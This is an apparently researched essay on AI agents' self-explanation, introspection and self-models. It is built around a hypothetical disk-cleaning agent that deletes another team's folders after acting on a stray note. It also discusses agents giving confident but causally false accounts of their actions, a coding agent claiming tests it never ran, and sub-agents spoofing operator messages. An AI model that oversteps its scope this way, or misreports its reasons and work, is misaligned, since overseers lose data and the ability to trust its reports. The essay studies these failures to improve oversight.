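Li expects privileged access to be common because a model already has its own computations available, while an outside explainer gets only what somebody extracts and has to learn to interpret it. Li also hopes that a model with this access could notice an unsafe plan and correct it before acting. For the disk-cleaning agent, this would be more useful than any later explanation, because team B would still have its folders.

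Li acknowledges that training a model to explain itself can change its behaviour, so the explanations it learned may no longer be true of it. Li also notes that many questions are too easy to test whether a model has special knowledge of itself. Anyone can see that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of", so a model can answer correctly without such knowledge.

### Predicting one's own answers

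*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of privileged access, in which models were asked about answers they had not yet given. In one example, the model sees the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and has to state the second character of the country it would name next, without first writing the country's name. If it would have answered "Togo", the correct response is "o".

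Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained other models on the same kind of data about that model. On new sets of questions, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. More training data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

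They then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training it to predict its own behaviour. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is the kind of causal link Li asks for, although the model was still wrong about itself in most cases.

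Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out its answer and then reads off the property it was asked about. This would also explain why models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write. These outputs are too long to work out internally before the first word of the reply.

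### Explanations that follow a changing model

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, address the problem of outdated training labels. They take an input that contains a cue, such as a multiple-choice question with the line "Hint: A", and run the original model on it with and without the cue. They use the two answers to write a label. If the model picks A with the hint and B without it, the label is that its response would change to B. If it picks B both times, the label is that its response would not change. They then train the model to produce these labels when asked how its answer would change without the cue.

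Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L(M) = E[−log p_M(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x))]

In the first part, q is the question about the cue and e is the correct label. This part falls as the model M gives e a higher probability. The second part, a regulariser, penalises unwanted change by measuring how far M's probabilities for its ordinary answers y have moved from those of the original model, p₀. λ sets the weight of this penalty and was 1 in the main experiments.

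The penalty reduces changes in behaviour but doesn't eliminate them, so after training some questions have two candidate explanations, one true of the original model and one true of the current model. Guo and colleagues call the match with the first "Orig" and the match with the second "Self". All the training labels described the original model, so a model that had only memorised the pattern in its labels should do better on Orig.

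It did better on Self in all three of their tasks, which used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The first task used hints in multiple-choice questions. The second used moral judgements of stories from Reddit, with a system prompt as the cue. The third used refusals of requests from users in different stated roles. Where the two explanations disagreed, the model gave the one true of its current behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the regulariser, the model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations matched the original model better than the current one.

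To check whether the model had drifted towards behaviour that is easier to describe, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the changed one on the hint task. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, the same as the changed model's score when explaining the original, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn. The changed model still explained its own behaviour better than the copy did.

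They also looked inside the model for a link between its answers and its explanations. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one but not the other. They copied activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, from one question's run into the other's, one layer and one token at a time, and measured how much each copy shifted the answer and the explanation. Across positions, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the regularised model and 0.527 in the unregularised one. Some correlation is unsurprising, since the prompt for the explanation includes the original question. The difference between the two models is better evidence that the regularised model uses some of the same computation to answer and to explain.

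Coupling also depends on the quality of the labels. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues kept rewriting the labels during training so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were random wrong answers. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels matched, but at 60% or below the explanations stopped matching either version of the model. The threshold may not apply to other kinds of error, because coupling also survived when all the labels came from a Llama model whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, though accuracy on Self fell from 88% to 69%. Guo and colleagues describe their account of when coupling emerges as incomplete, and a test of different learning rates produced evidence against it.

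For anyone who maintains an agent, the most useful result may be that a model's explanations also covered behaviour it learned from other training. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain its answers to real ones. It correctly explained its behaviour on the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time, though it had never seen an explanation for them. By comparison, before any explanation training, the original model matched the correct explanation only 14–18% of the time on the three main tasks. But each model learned to explain one task with one kind of cue, and someone had already picked out the cue.

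### How well current models know their own behaviour

Zeng and colleagues built a broader benchmark of behavioural self-modelling, with nine kinds of question. Four are about edits to a prompt: whether an edit would change the model's answer, how often it would, which of three edits is most likely to, and what edit the model would write to change its own answer. A fifth is about which part of the prompt matters most. In the other four, the model has to predict its full output, its chance of being right, or how often some feature will appear in its output, or recall how confident it was in an earlier answer.

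High scores on such questions can be misleading. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that uses only how often each outcome occurs. A model that does no better than the dummy scores zero. A perfect score is 1 minus the dummy's score, so it can be well below 1. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147.

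One failure involves simple arithmetic. The model has to add the weights of Grace, who weighs 125 pounds, and Alex, who weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so the correct answer is 623. The edited prompt adds a remark that the dataset lists Alex's weight as 497 pounds, one less than the calculated weight. With the remark, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When asked whether the edit would change their answer, both said no, explaining that they would use the stated relationship and ignore the remark. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction and was right, since it changed its answer in only three of ten trials.

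The predictions sensibly described what a careful solver would do, which is why they are a warning for agents. If the engineer asked the disk-cleaning agent whether a stray note could lead it to delete another team's folders, it might just as sensibly answer no.

Models can also misidentify which part of a prompt affected their answer. Zeng and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 a problem about how many hours a jigsaw would take, with an added instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model ignored the instruction in all five trials and answered one hour. Asked which part of the prompt most affected its answer, it chose the instruction. Removing the instruction didn't change the answer, but removing the request for an answer in hours changed it every time, usually to 60. The note about team B's folders stands out in the same way, so the agent might name it as the cause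 whether or not it affected the agent's behavior.

Zeng and colleagues trained three open models on questions built from roughly 100 public datasets, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. All three models improved in average skill on source material kept out of training. Training on one kind of question often helped with others, though unevenly.

Model size may help too. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their classification of it. Larger models were much more likely to produce an edit that worked. Kalyvas and colleagues still recommend testing whether such explanations are reliable.

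### Testing explanations by editing prompts

Most of these experiments plant a cue or choose the edit in advance, but in practice people want explanations for behaviour that nobody planned. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues study such cases with an automated system called CHIVE. They judge explanations by counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do if the input were different.

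CHIVE runs a model many times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second model looks for unexpected behaviour, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt and rerunning it. For example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number by the first value, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, typically treating "max" as the upper limit. If the names caused the error, changing them should make it less frequent. When CHIVE renamed the two values "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses.

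Karvonen and colleagues score predictions about individual edits rather than treating CHIVE's written explanations as the truth, because many of those explanations probably miss something. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less.

They first used these claims to test the main alternative to asking the model, reading its activations from outside. They tried three tools. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features with short labels. Another model, Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits on Gemma with and without each tool. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.814 from the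 transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly described the causal link in three of the 479 claims where the edit did matter. In the disk-cleaning case, such a tool might show that the model was processing the note and planning to delete the folders, which the engineer already knows from the log.

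Earlier studies found these tools useful, but they tested models that researchers had trained to hide some peculiarity. An auditor of such a model can search its activations for a concept that is absent from the prompt. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is often already in the prompt, so finding it in the activations doesn't distinguish it from everything else the model read. The result doesn't rule out better tools, or methods that intervene on activations instead of only reading them.

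### Predicting an edit is easier than naming a cause

Karvonen and colleagues next trained models on CHIVE's results in two ways. For prediction, they showed a model its own response and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, yes or no. For explanation, they asked the model why it had behaved that way and trained it to write out the causes CHIVE had found, along with the supporting experiments.

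Training on prediction improved both Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on new cases from the same source, on transcripts from an automated safety-testing tool, and on questions with planted hints, a task the training had not included. On the new cases and the safety-testing transcripts, both models did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same text.

Training the models to explain their answers had mixed results. The larger model became better at mentioning a hint only when the hint had mattered, with accuracy rising from 59% to 68%. The smaller model didn't improve. On moral judgements where the user had volunteered an opinion, it learned to attribute its answers to that opinion, but did so about equally often whether the opinion had changed its answer (84% of cases) or not (82%).

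The explanations could also do harm. Karvonen and colleagues gave them to other models, which then predicted the effects of edits. Weaker models did better with the explanations, but stronger ones did worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. They could mislead a skilled investigator in the same way.

This suggests asking the agent "Would you have deleted team B's folders if the note had not been in memory?" rather than "Why did you delete them?" The agent then makes a prediction that the engineer can check, instead of picking a cause from everything in its context. Karvonen and colleagues say that predicting the result of an edit is not useful in itself, since anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens. But the prediction could be valuable for an agent that changes real systems, where a rerun is much harder. The engineer can only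 ask about the note, though, if they already suspect it.

### Does the model know anything that an outsider doesn't?

If a model can predict its own behavior only because it has learned from examples of that behavior, another model could learn to make the same predictions. People might then prefer an explanation that does not come from the agent under investigation.

The evidence for privileged access is weakest on the questions that most resemble the disk-cleaning case. Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict if a hint or a challenge from the user would sway them. Llama 70B was right about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Zeng and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for models explaining themselves. After training, Qwen could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, though an advantage did appear between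 Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B on one kind of question. Because the advantage was inconsistent, they call their gains self-modelling and not introspection.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about themselves and each other, and neither model had an advantage on itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* had found such an advantage for the same two models on questions with planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or a model may need much more data on varied tasks before any private information starts to help.

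Introspective coupling is the best evidence for asking the agent, because the model described changes in its behaviour that nobody had labelled for it. But so far this evidence covers only a few narrow tasks. For most questions about why an agent acted, a capable outside model with the full log may answer as well as the agent.

### From single answers to long runs

The case for training models to explain single answers is good. Trained models can predict much better than untrained ones whether a given change to the prompt would alter their response, and on some tasks their explanations stay accurate as their behaviour changes. Models cannot yet reliably answer an open "why?".

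None of these studies tests explanations of a long agent run. Karvonen and colleagues included some conversations with tools, but the prompts in their main set were at most 8,000 characters long, and each claim concerned a single response. Zeng and colleagues trained models on longer exchanges with simulated users and tools, where the models had to predict how a change partway through would affect a judge's rating of the rest. This training improved two of the three models on the benchmark and made the third worse. But the benchmark uses single prompts, and they list tools, memory and long context among the things it does not capture.

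Long runs are probably harder for an agent to predict. Models in Binder and colleagues' experiments already failed on a film review, and a run of 23 deletions also depends on what the server returns at each step. The note might have affected an early plan that led to the deletions many calls later. To say what would have happened without the note, the agent would have to predict a different plan and everything that followed from it.

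The agent may also no longer have the relevant text. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the question about the cue came with the original input. After compaction, however, the disk-cleaning agent might have to answer from a summary that leaves out the note. The model cannot access the activations from the earlier call, so even perfect introspection would not recover what happened. The engineer could reduce this problem by copying the exact prompt used just before the deletions from the log and adding the question to it.

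Even then, the answer would be a lead to follow up. In small trials, Zeng and colleagues found that self-reports could suggest useful hypotheses for people testing models or improving prompts, but the benefits were small and varied with the setting. An outside model might suggest the same hypotheses. Researchers had reported using an activation-reading tool to find the causes of four puzzling behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues described only the behaviours to two older Opus models. For every behaviour, each model named the reported cause within its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The engineer could ask both the agent and an outside model, then use the reruns to test the causes they name.

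## The case for a separate self-model

Even if the reruns show that the note led to the deletions, the agent will be just as likely on its next job to act on a stray note and to trust its forecast too much.

Logs, provenance graphs and explanations mostly help people reviewing a past run. An agent about to delete another folder needs an accurate description of itself at that moment, including what it is allowed to touch and how far it can trust its own forecasts. The argument for a self-model is that this description must be tied more closely to the agent than an ordinary description is.

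### Causal connection

In the 1980s, computer scientists designing programs that could inspect and change themselves worked out what such a tie would involve. Smith's MIT thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I* (1982), showed how to build a system that reasons about its own inferences. Smith later explained in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* that such a system's account of itself must be "causally connected" as well as true, meaning that the account changes when the system changes, and changing the account changes the system.

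Smith's example is a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs to know what they were doing when the boat went over, so a general description of themselves would be useless. Any better theory they come up with has to affect how they paddle afterwards.

Maes's *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987) illustrated the same idea with a program that steers a robot arm. If someone pushes the arm, the position stored in the program changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. A reflective system has structures that represent the system itself and are linked to it in the same way.

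The two directions of causal connection suggest two tests of whether something is a self-model. A self-model's purpose suggests a third, because a description that fits only past events can't guide the next decision.

- Prediction: does it correctly predict what the agent will do in new cases?
- Tracking: when the agent changes, does the description change too?
- Control: if someone alters the description, does the agent's behaviour change to match?

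The comparison below covers a log, a maintained self-model and a short biography in the agent's prompt, such as "You are a careful assistant that removes old build folders."

| | Prediction | Tracking | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Not until someone generalises from it | Yes, for changes that the scaffold records | Only if the scaffold feeds it back to the agent |
| Biography in the prompt | Only where it happens to be true | No, someone has to rewrite it | Sometimes, because the model may follow it |
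| Maintained self-model | Yes, if evidence keeps correcting it | Yes, if it receives news of each change | Yes, if the agent relies on it when choosing |

Nakajima's ActiveGraph is an exception among logs, because editing an event in a fork can change what the agent does next. The biography can also influence the agent, as any instruction can, but unlike a log, it would not change when the note about team B's folders arrived.

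Maes describes two ways to keep a self-representation consistent with the system. In procedural reflection, the code that runs the system is also its description of itself, so the two are always consistent. But this code has to run efficiently and also be easy to reason about, and these aims often conflict. In declarative reflection, the description is a separate set of statements, for example that a computation must finish within a certain time. The software that runs the system then has to make these statements true, and Maes considered it an open question to what extent anyone could build such software.

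An AI agent needs both kinds. Its scaffold can use the same list of tools to determine which calls to run and to show the agent what it can do, so that part of the self-model is accurate by construction. But nobody can read a language model's weights as a description of its habits. A statement such as "this agent treats notes as permission" has to be recorded separately, with no guarantee that it is true or that the model will act on it.

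### Robots that model their own bodies

Roboticists have had to solve the first half of this problem, which is keeping a separate description accurate. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a four-legged robot that worked out the structure of its own body. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. Software generated 15 candidate models of the body that could explain the readings, then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, and the software used the result to improve the models. After 16 movements, the software used the best model as a simulator to design a way of walking.

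In 30 trials, the robot found the correct arrangement of its limbs 13 times. Two versions that chose their movements at random, using the same number of movements and similar computing effort, found it 7 and 8 times. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot's estimates of the leg's new length, 9.7 cm, were off by an average of 2.2 cm, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the random versions. It used the corrected model to design a new gait and moved forward again.

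This model passes all three tests, though imperfectly. It predicted how the robot would move, it changed when the leg changed, and the new gait came from it. But it represented the limbs correctly in fewer than half of the trials, and the distances the robot covered did not exactly match those in the simulation.

Later robots learn about themselves in less demanding ways. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a legged robot with 12 joints that learns a model of its own movement from a single camera, without being told the shape of its body, and can use the model to detect damage. The method in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) uses only motion readings from the damaged robot's normal walk and avoids random test movements, which could cause further damage. A disk-cleaning agent is similarly limited because it can't delete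 folders on a live server to learn how it behaves. It would have to learn from ordinary jobs or experiment on a copy.

There is also evidence that a robot can recover without working out what has happened to it. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, point out that Bongard's method can waste effort on parts of the model that don't matter for the task, and that a gait designed in simulation may fail on the real robot even if the model is accurate. Their six-legged robot keeps its old self-model, learns which movements turn out differently in reality, and avoids them. With 25 physical tests and about 20 minutes of running time, this approach consistently did substantially better than Bongard's method.

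In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used simulation before deployment to build a map of about 13,000 gaits and their expected speeds. When a damaged robot slows down, it tries a promising gait, measures the speed, and revises its estimates for that gait and similar ones. It repeats this until a gait reaches at least 90% of the best speed still predicted. Across four kinds of damage, this typically took about a minute and eight trials. The robot walked at 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second with the new gaits, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 with a standard gait.

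The robot's map passes the same three tests because it predicts how the robot will perform, changes after damage and determines what the robot tries next. Cully and colleagues present this as recovery without self-diagnosis. The result is better evidence against one kind of self-model, a full account of the body's mechanics, than against self-models in general. A record of what the agent can do, and how well, may be enough to choose the next action.

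Each approach has drawbacks. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, modelling the body takes many samples but can handle very large changes, while methods that adapt behaviour directly often rely on the damaged robot still resembling its earlier simulation. A record that the disk-cleaning agent's forecasts run too high would improve its next forecast, but it would not explain the error or why the agent deleted team B's folders.

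### Training an agent to act on its self-model

The robots' software planned with their self-models, but a neural network might contain a good description of itself without using it. To overcome this problem, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz trained agents in a simulated building (*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, 2022).

The building has a central room and four outer rooms, with a duck in each outer room. Every duck has a nonsense tag such as "dax" or "plork". The agent starts in the central room, receives an instruction to collect the duck with a certain tag, and earns a reward if it reaches the right one. There is a 10% chance that the tags move between trials, so the agent has to remember their locations and notice changes.

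Researchers can read such a belief with a decoder, a small network that translates the agent's memory into a statement about where each tag is. The statement may be correct, but the agent doesn't use it, so editing it has no effect. An obvious remedy is to feed the statement back in. The agent's next memory is then

mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, mₜ)

where x is what the agent observes, z is the statement and m is its memory. This barely helped. The statement came from the memory in the first place, so the network could ignore it and lose nothing.

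Roy and colleagues therefore replaced the current memory with the memory from the start of the episode, m₀, during some of the training:

m′ₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, m₀)

The agent has now lost everything it learned during the episode except what is in the statement. To do well, it has to write useful statements and act on them. The researchers tried three training objectives. One rewarded the agent for collecting the right duck after its memory was reset. Another trained it to rebuild the memory it would have had without the reset, and the third trained it to imitate the actions it would have taken.

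To test control, they inserted a statement that placed the wanted duck in a randomly chosen room, and checked whether the agent went there next. With the ordinary decoder this could have no effect, and with the fed-back decoder the effect was tiny. When the statements were simple codes for the location of every tag, all three new methods made the agent follow the false statement much more often. With English sentences, the reward method worked best, imitation worked moderately well and rebuilding the memory made little progress. In a separate test, inserting correct locations helped the agents collect more rewards.

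This is the clearest demonstration that training can give a readable self-model real influence over a neural network. However, the researchers had to reset the agent's memory whenever they inserted a statement, so that no memory contradicted it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the agent would follow the statement or its memory if they conflicted. The reward method also teaches an agent to write what is useful, and Roy and colleagues caution that useful statements may be less faithful on other tasks. The self-model covered only beliefs about the ducks, not goals or plans. They leave it to future work to apply the method beyond agents trained by reward.

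### Who may write each field

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* calls its proposed design SARSI. By "self-aware" it means that an agent can represent and use facts about itself, not that it has experiences. The proposed self-model has 11 fields, each with its own source of evidence. With examples from the disk-cleaning case, they are:

| Field | Example | Source of the value |
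|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's ID, version and owner | Signed manifest and release registry |
| Goals | Free 40 GB | Goal contracts from the owner or governing body |
| Scope | Team A's build folders older than seven days | Signed scope contract and task-routing policy |
| Competence | How often its cleaning jobs succeed | Hidden benchmarks and verified tasks |
| Knowledge | Which facts it observed and which it inferred | Provenance graph and store of claims |
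| Uncertainty | How far to trust a 90% forecast | Calibration models and past outcomes |
| Task state | Space freed so far and space still needed | Scheduler and task database |
| Authority | The deletion tool and the limits on its use | Policy engine, tool registry and credential service |
| Relationships | The engineer's role and who may receive data | Owner's control system and communication policy |
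| Development | Past failures and version changes | Audit log, evaluation reports and version history |
| Improvement | What a proposed change should achieve | Improvement manager and release evidence |

The language model may read these fields, interpret them and propose updates, but services outside its control write the authoritative values. According to the proposal, the main danger is that the agent gives a fluent but inaccurate account of itself.

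The disk-cleaning case shows why the restriction matters. If the model could write its own history, it could record "removed the folders because they were old" as fact, and later jobs would rely on that. If it could write its scope, the note might lead it to add team B's folders, and deleting them would then pass every later check against the self-model. Identity needs protection because a replacement model might otherwise treat its predecessor's record as its own.

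This restriction on write access is compatible with causal connection. A field passes the control test if changing it changes the agent's behaviour, regardless of who is allowed to make the change. The engineer could widen the scope field and expect the agent to follow the new scope, but the agent could only request that change.

Competence shows how evidence would update a field. For each family of tasks j, the simplest version of SARSI represents the agent's chance of success as a probability distribution:

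Cⱼ ~ Beta(αⱼ, βⱼ)

The average of this distribution is α / (α + β). Suppose both values start at 1, and each verified success adds 1 to α and each verified failure adds 1 to β. After nine successes and one failure, the agent's estimated chance of success is 10/12, or 83%. If the engineer counts the disk job as a second failure, the estimate falls to 10/13, or 77%. SARSI would also weight each result by how similar the task was and how reliable the evaluator is.

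Before a job, ordinary code would select the relevant parts of the self-model and put them in the prompt with pointers to their evidence. Afterwards, the system would compare the predicted success, cost and risk with the verified results. It would lower its confidence in its estimates when the model, tools or environment changed.

One weakness is that someone has to choose the families of tasks, and could choose them too broadly. A single success rate for all cleaning jobs would hide a fault that appears only when memory contains a note about somebody else's files. The larger weakness is that SARSI is only a design, and the proposal reports no implementation or controlled user study. Nobody yet knows whether a language model would act reliably on these fields.

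### A running system

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) reports on an agent that ran for one operator over 23 days, 19 of them operating days. The agent keeps ten append-only stores of facts, tasks, past cases and other records. Before each cycle of work, ordinary code writes a summary called the sensorium into the prompt. The summary covers the time, pending jobs, the state of any sub-agents and recent performance, including the success rate and failures.

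The agent receives this summary without asking for it because, Brady argues, it would otherwise have to decide whether to check its own condition before it could tell whether checking was worthwhile. An early version measured performance only since the last restart, so the figures were noisy and reset at every restart. Calculating them from stored history fixed both problems.

Over the deployment, the agent made 3,797 tool calls, of which 138 failed. It once noticed that its overall statistics disagreed with the records of individual cycles, and wrote an assessment that matched the underlying bug. It also found that a tool let sub-agents insert messages that appeared to come from the operator. Brady confirmed the flaw and replaced the tool. This kind of self-knowledge is useful because it covers the whole system, including parts that aren't visible from any single model call.

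The episodes are still weak evidence for the sensorium in particular. Brady chose five of them as illustrations from 98 diagnostic entries, did not audit how often the agent's diagnoses were right, and did not run the system with individual components removed. Brady reports that before the sensorium was added, the agent failed to mention earlier work when it resumed a session, and it delegated tasks without knowing whether its sub-agents were healthy. That suggests the sensorium affects behaviour, but other parts of the system may have changed too.

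Springdrift tracks the agent's state well because code recalculates the sensorium every cycle. It is weaker on prediction, since a recent success rate is not a forecast for the next job. It is also less strict than SARSI about which component writes each part of the record. Code calculates the success rate, but it uses narrative entries that a language model writes after each cycle. If the disk-cleaning agent ran on Springdrift and its entry wrongly described the job as a success, the sensorium could show a success rate that was too high even if the code worked correctly.

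### Can anyone prove that an agent needs a self-model?

*No Selves, No Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) offers mathematical proofs that certain abilities require an agent to represent itself. Bennett argues elsewhere that the same representations are necessary for human-like consciousness, but the proofs concern behaviour and don't depend on that claim.

The simplest result is Bennett's proof that an agent's internal state must distinguish events it caused from identical-looking events it only observed, whenever knowing the difference would improve its choices. Suppose another team freed 5 GB while the disk-cleaning agent was working. Without this distinction, the agent would credit itself with the extra space and overestimate how much it would free next time. The proof needs few assumptions, because an agent cannot act on a distinction that its state does not contain.

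Another theorem concerns a speaker who has to send one bit (0 or 1) to a listener. Half the listeners read the signal literally and the other half reverse it. The speaker may send one test signal first. A speaker who can adapt the final signal to the listener's response has a strategy that always succeeds, while one who can't will succeed at most half the time. In simulations with more symbols and two well-chosen test signals, speakers succeeded 92.6% of the time, compared with 18.5% for those who assumed that the listener was the one they had trained with. Bennett concludes that reliable self-report requires what he calls a second-order self, a model of how the audience will interpret the report.

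The last of these theorems concerns an agent that can exploit a partner who trusts it, where the partner knows this. If the agent cannot rule out exploitation, the only equilibrium is one without trust. If it can give up that option by reducing its own payoff by c, where c is less than 1, there is an equilibrium in which it does so and the partner trusts it. The agent then receives 1 − c and the partner receives 1. Bennett holds that making this commitment requires a third-order self, which binds the agent's future self. In the same way, the engineer might let the agent work unattended once it had given up access to team B's folders. But a server administrator could remove that access with the same effect on trust, whatever the agent represented about itself.

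These theorems prove that an agent's state must contain certain information, which is a weaker requirement than maintaining a self-model. A log field that records who caused each change would satisfy the first theorem, if the agent could read it. The proofs are more useful for deciding what a self-model should contain than for showing that it must be a separate record.

### Could an outside observer hold the model instead?

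Karvonen and colleagues found that an outside model can often predict a language model's behaviour as well as the model itself can. An engineer might therefore reasonably prefer an independent observer to an agent that keeps a record of itself.

Bennett has a theorem about observers too. Suppose that every hypothesis on which a mind produced some behaviour makes that behaviour at most ε times as likely as random noise does. The observer's probability that a mind produced it is then at most

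εP(mind) / (εP(mind) + P(noise))

If the two were equally likely beforehand and ε is 0.01, this is about 1%. An observer who only watches and has poor hypotheses could therefore mistake purposeful behaviour for noise. But Bongard's robot learned faster by choosing informative tests, and an engineer who can fork a run can also choose tests.

A better reply accepts much of the objection. SARSI already relies on outside services for its authoritative values, and where they keep the file matters less than whether the agent can use it in time. If an observer's prediction reaches the agent before it deletes team B's folders, and changes what it does, the prediction serves as a self-model. It can't serve that purpose if it reaches the engineer the next morning, after the folders are gone.

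The observer could also block the deletions without telling the agent anything. For a fixed rule, such as a ban on touching team B's folders, this is simpler and safer than relying on the agent to consult a description of itself. But blocking wouldn't have helped with the 45 GB forecast, because the forecast broke no rule. To plan the next job better, whatever makes the forecast needs access to the error in the last one.

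### Is a self-model only a database?

*Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents* (Sushri, Dass and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-model for VERA, a program that helps students build and simulate models of ecosystems. Developers wrote the self-model by hand from the software's documentation, and it describes VERA's tasks, methods and concepts. When a student asks how VERA works, a language model retrieves relevant entries from the self-model and writes an answer. Sushri and colleagues tried the system on 66 questions and called the preliminary results promising.

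Like a searchable manual, this may be a good way to answer questions, but it has little causal connection to VERA. If the developers changed how VERA runs simulations, somebody would have to update the entries. Changing the entries would change the answers students get, but not how the simulations run.

SARSI's fields would also be stored in databases, so how an agent stores them can't settle the objection. The engineer could settle it for the disk-cleaning agent with an experiment on a copy of the server. In half of the runs, the self-model would record that the agent's space forecasts are usually accurate, and in the other half that they are usually a third too high. The prompts would otherwise be identical. The entry would be affecting the agent's behaviour if the agent lowered its forecasts or measured the folders more carefully in the second group, but would be just a row in a database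 if the agent behaved the same way in both.

Mistakes are also more harmful in a self-model that passes that test, because it controls behaviour. A wrong log entry misleads whoever reads it, but a wrong entry in such a self-model can make the agent act badly. An agent whose self-model overstated its competence might delete more folders before checking the disk. The engineer would therefore also need to try the self-model on new jobs, and to change the agent's tools or model and check whether the self-model was updated to match.

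## Whether a coherent explanation can be causally false

An agent's own account of why it did something can be clear, consistent and plausible but causally false, so it is one likely source of wrong entries in a self-model.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

| Fault | Example from the disk-cleaning job | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | "I deleted only team A's folders, including three of team B's" | Reading the explanation |
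| Incomplete | "I deleted them because they were old", when five other old team B folders survived | Asking why these folders went and not the others |
| Causally false | "I deleted them because the note listed them", when the agent had misread the ownership labels | Removing the note and rerunning the agent |
| Unsupported though true | The note did cause the deletions, but the agent names it only because it looks like a likely cause | Changing the real cause and seeing whether the explanation changes too |

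A reader can spot an incoherent explanation without knowing anything about the run, but finding a causally false one requires an experiment, because a false cause can fit the action as well as the real one. An unsupported explanation is the hardest to catch because the agent's answer is right this time, even though it would have given the same answer if it had misread the labels. All four faults concern reasons, unlike a false claim about events, such as a coding agent's report that it passed tests it never ran.

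*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) measured both how often a language model's changes to a system helped and how often the model correctly named the mechanism that would make them work. When the model tuned a compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program, 72% of its changes helped, but only 41% of the mechanisms it named matched the measurements. In one case the program ran up to 1.3% faster while the memory statistic that the model had credited stayed flat. When the model tuned the training of a neural network, 60% of its changes helped and 90% of the mechanisms matched. Its explanations had the same orderly structure throughout because the output format required it.

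Chacón Sartori puts the measurement error at 10 to 15 percentage points, and the two tasks differed in many ways besides how much the model could observe. The explanations were also about why a change works, and a model can be wrong about that but right about why it chose the change. For example, it may have chosen a change because it expected fewer memory delays, even if the change worked for another reason. Testing an agent's account of its own reasons requires a different experiment.

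### When either of two causes would have been enough

The usual check on a named cause is to remove it and rerun the agent. This check fails when two causes were present and either would have been enough. Suppose the note lists team B's three folders, and the server's ownership labels are also so confusing that the agent takes those folders for team A's. The engineer would get these results:

| Note | Labels | Team B's three folders |
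|---|---|---|
| Present | Confusing | Deleted |
| Removed | Confusing | Deleted |
| Present | Clear | Deleted |
| Removed | Clear | Kept |

If the engineer removes only the note or clears up only the labels, the folders still disappear, so each cause looks harmless. An engineer who stopped after these two tests would call the agent's explanation false whichever cause it named. Hu and colleagues' measure of causal contribution would be zero for both the note's author and whoever wrote the labels, even though the folders are gone. The engineer has to remove both causes at the same time to see that they mattered.

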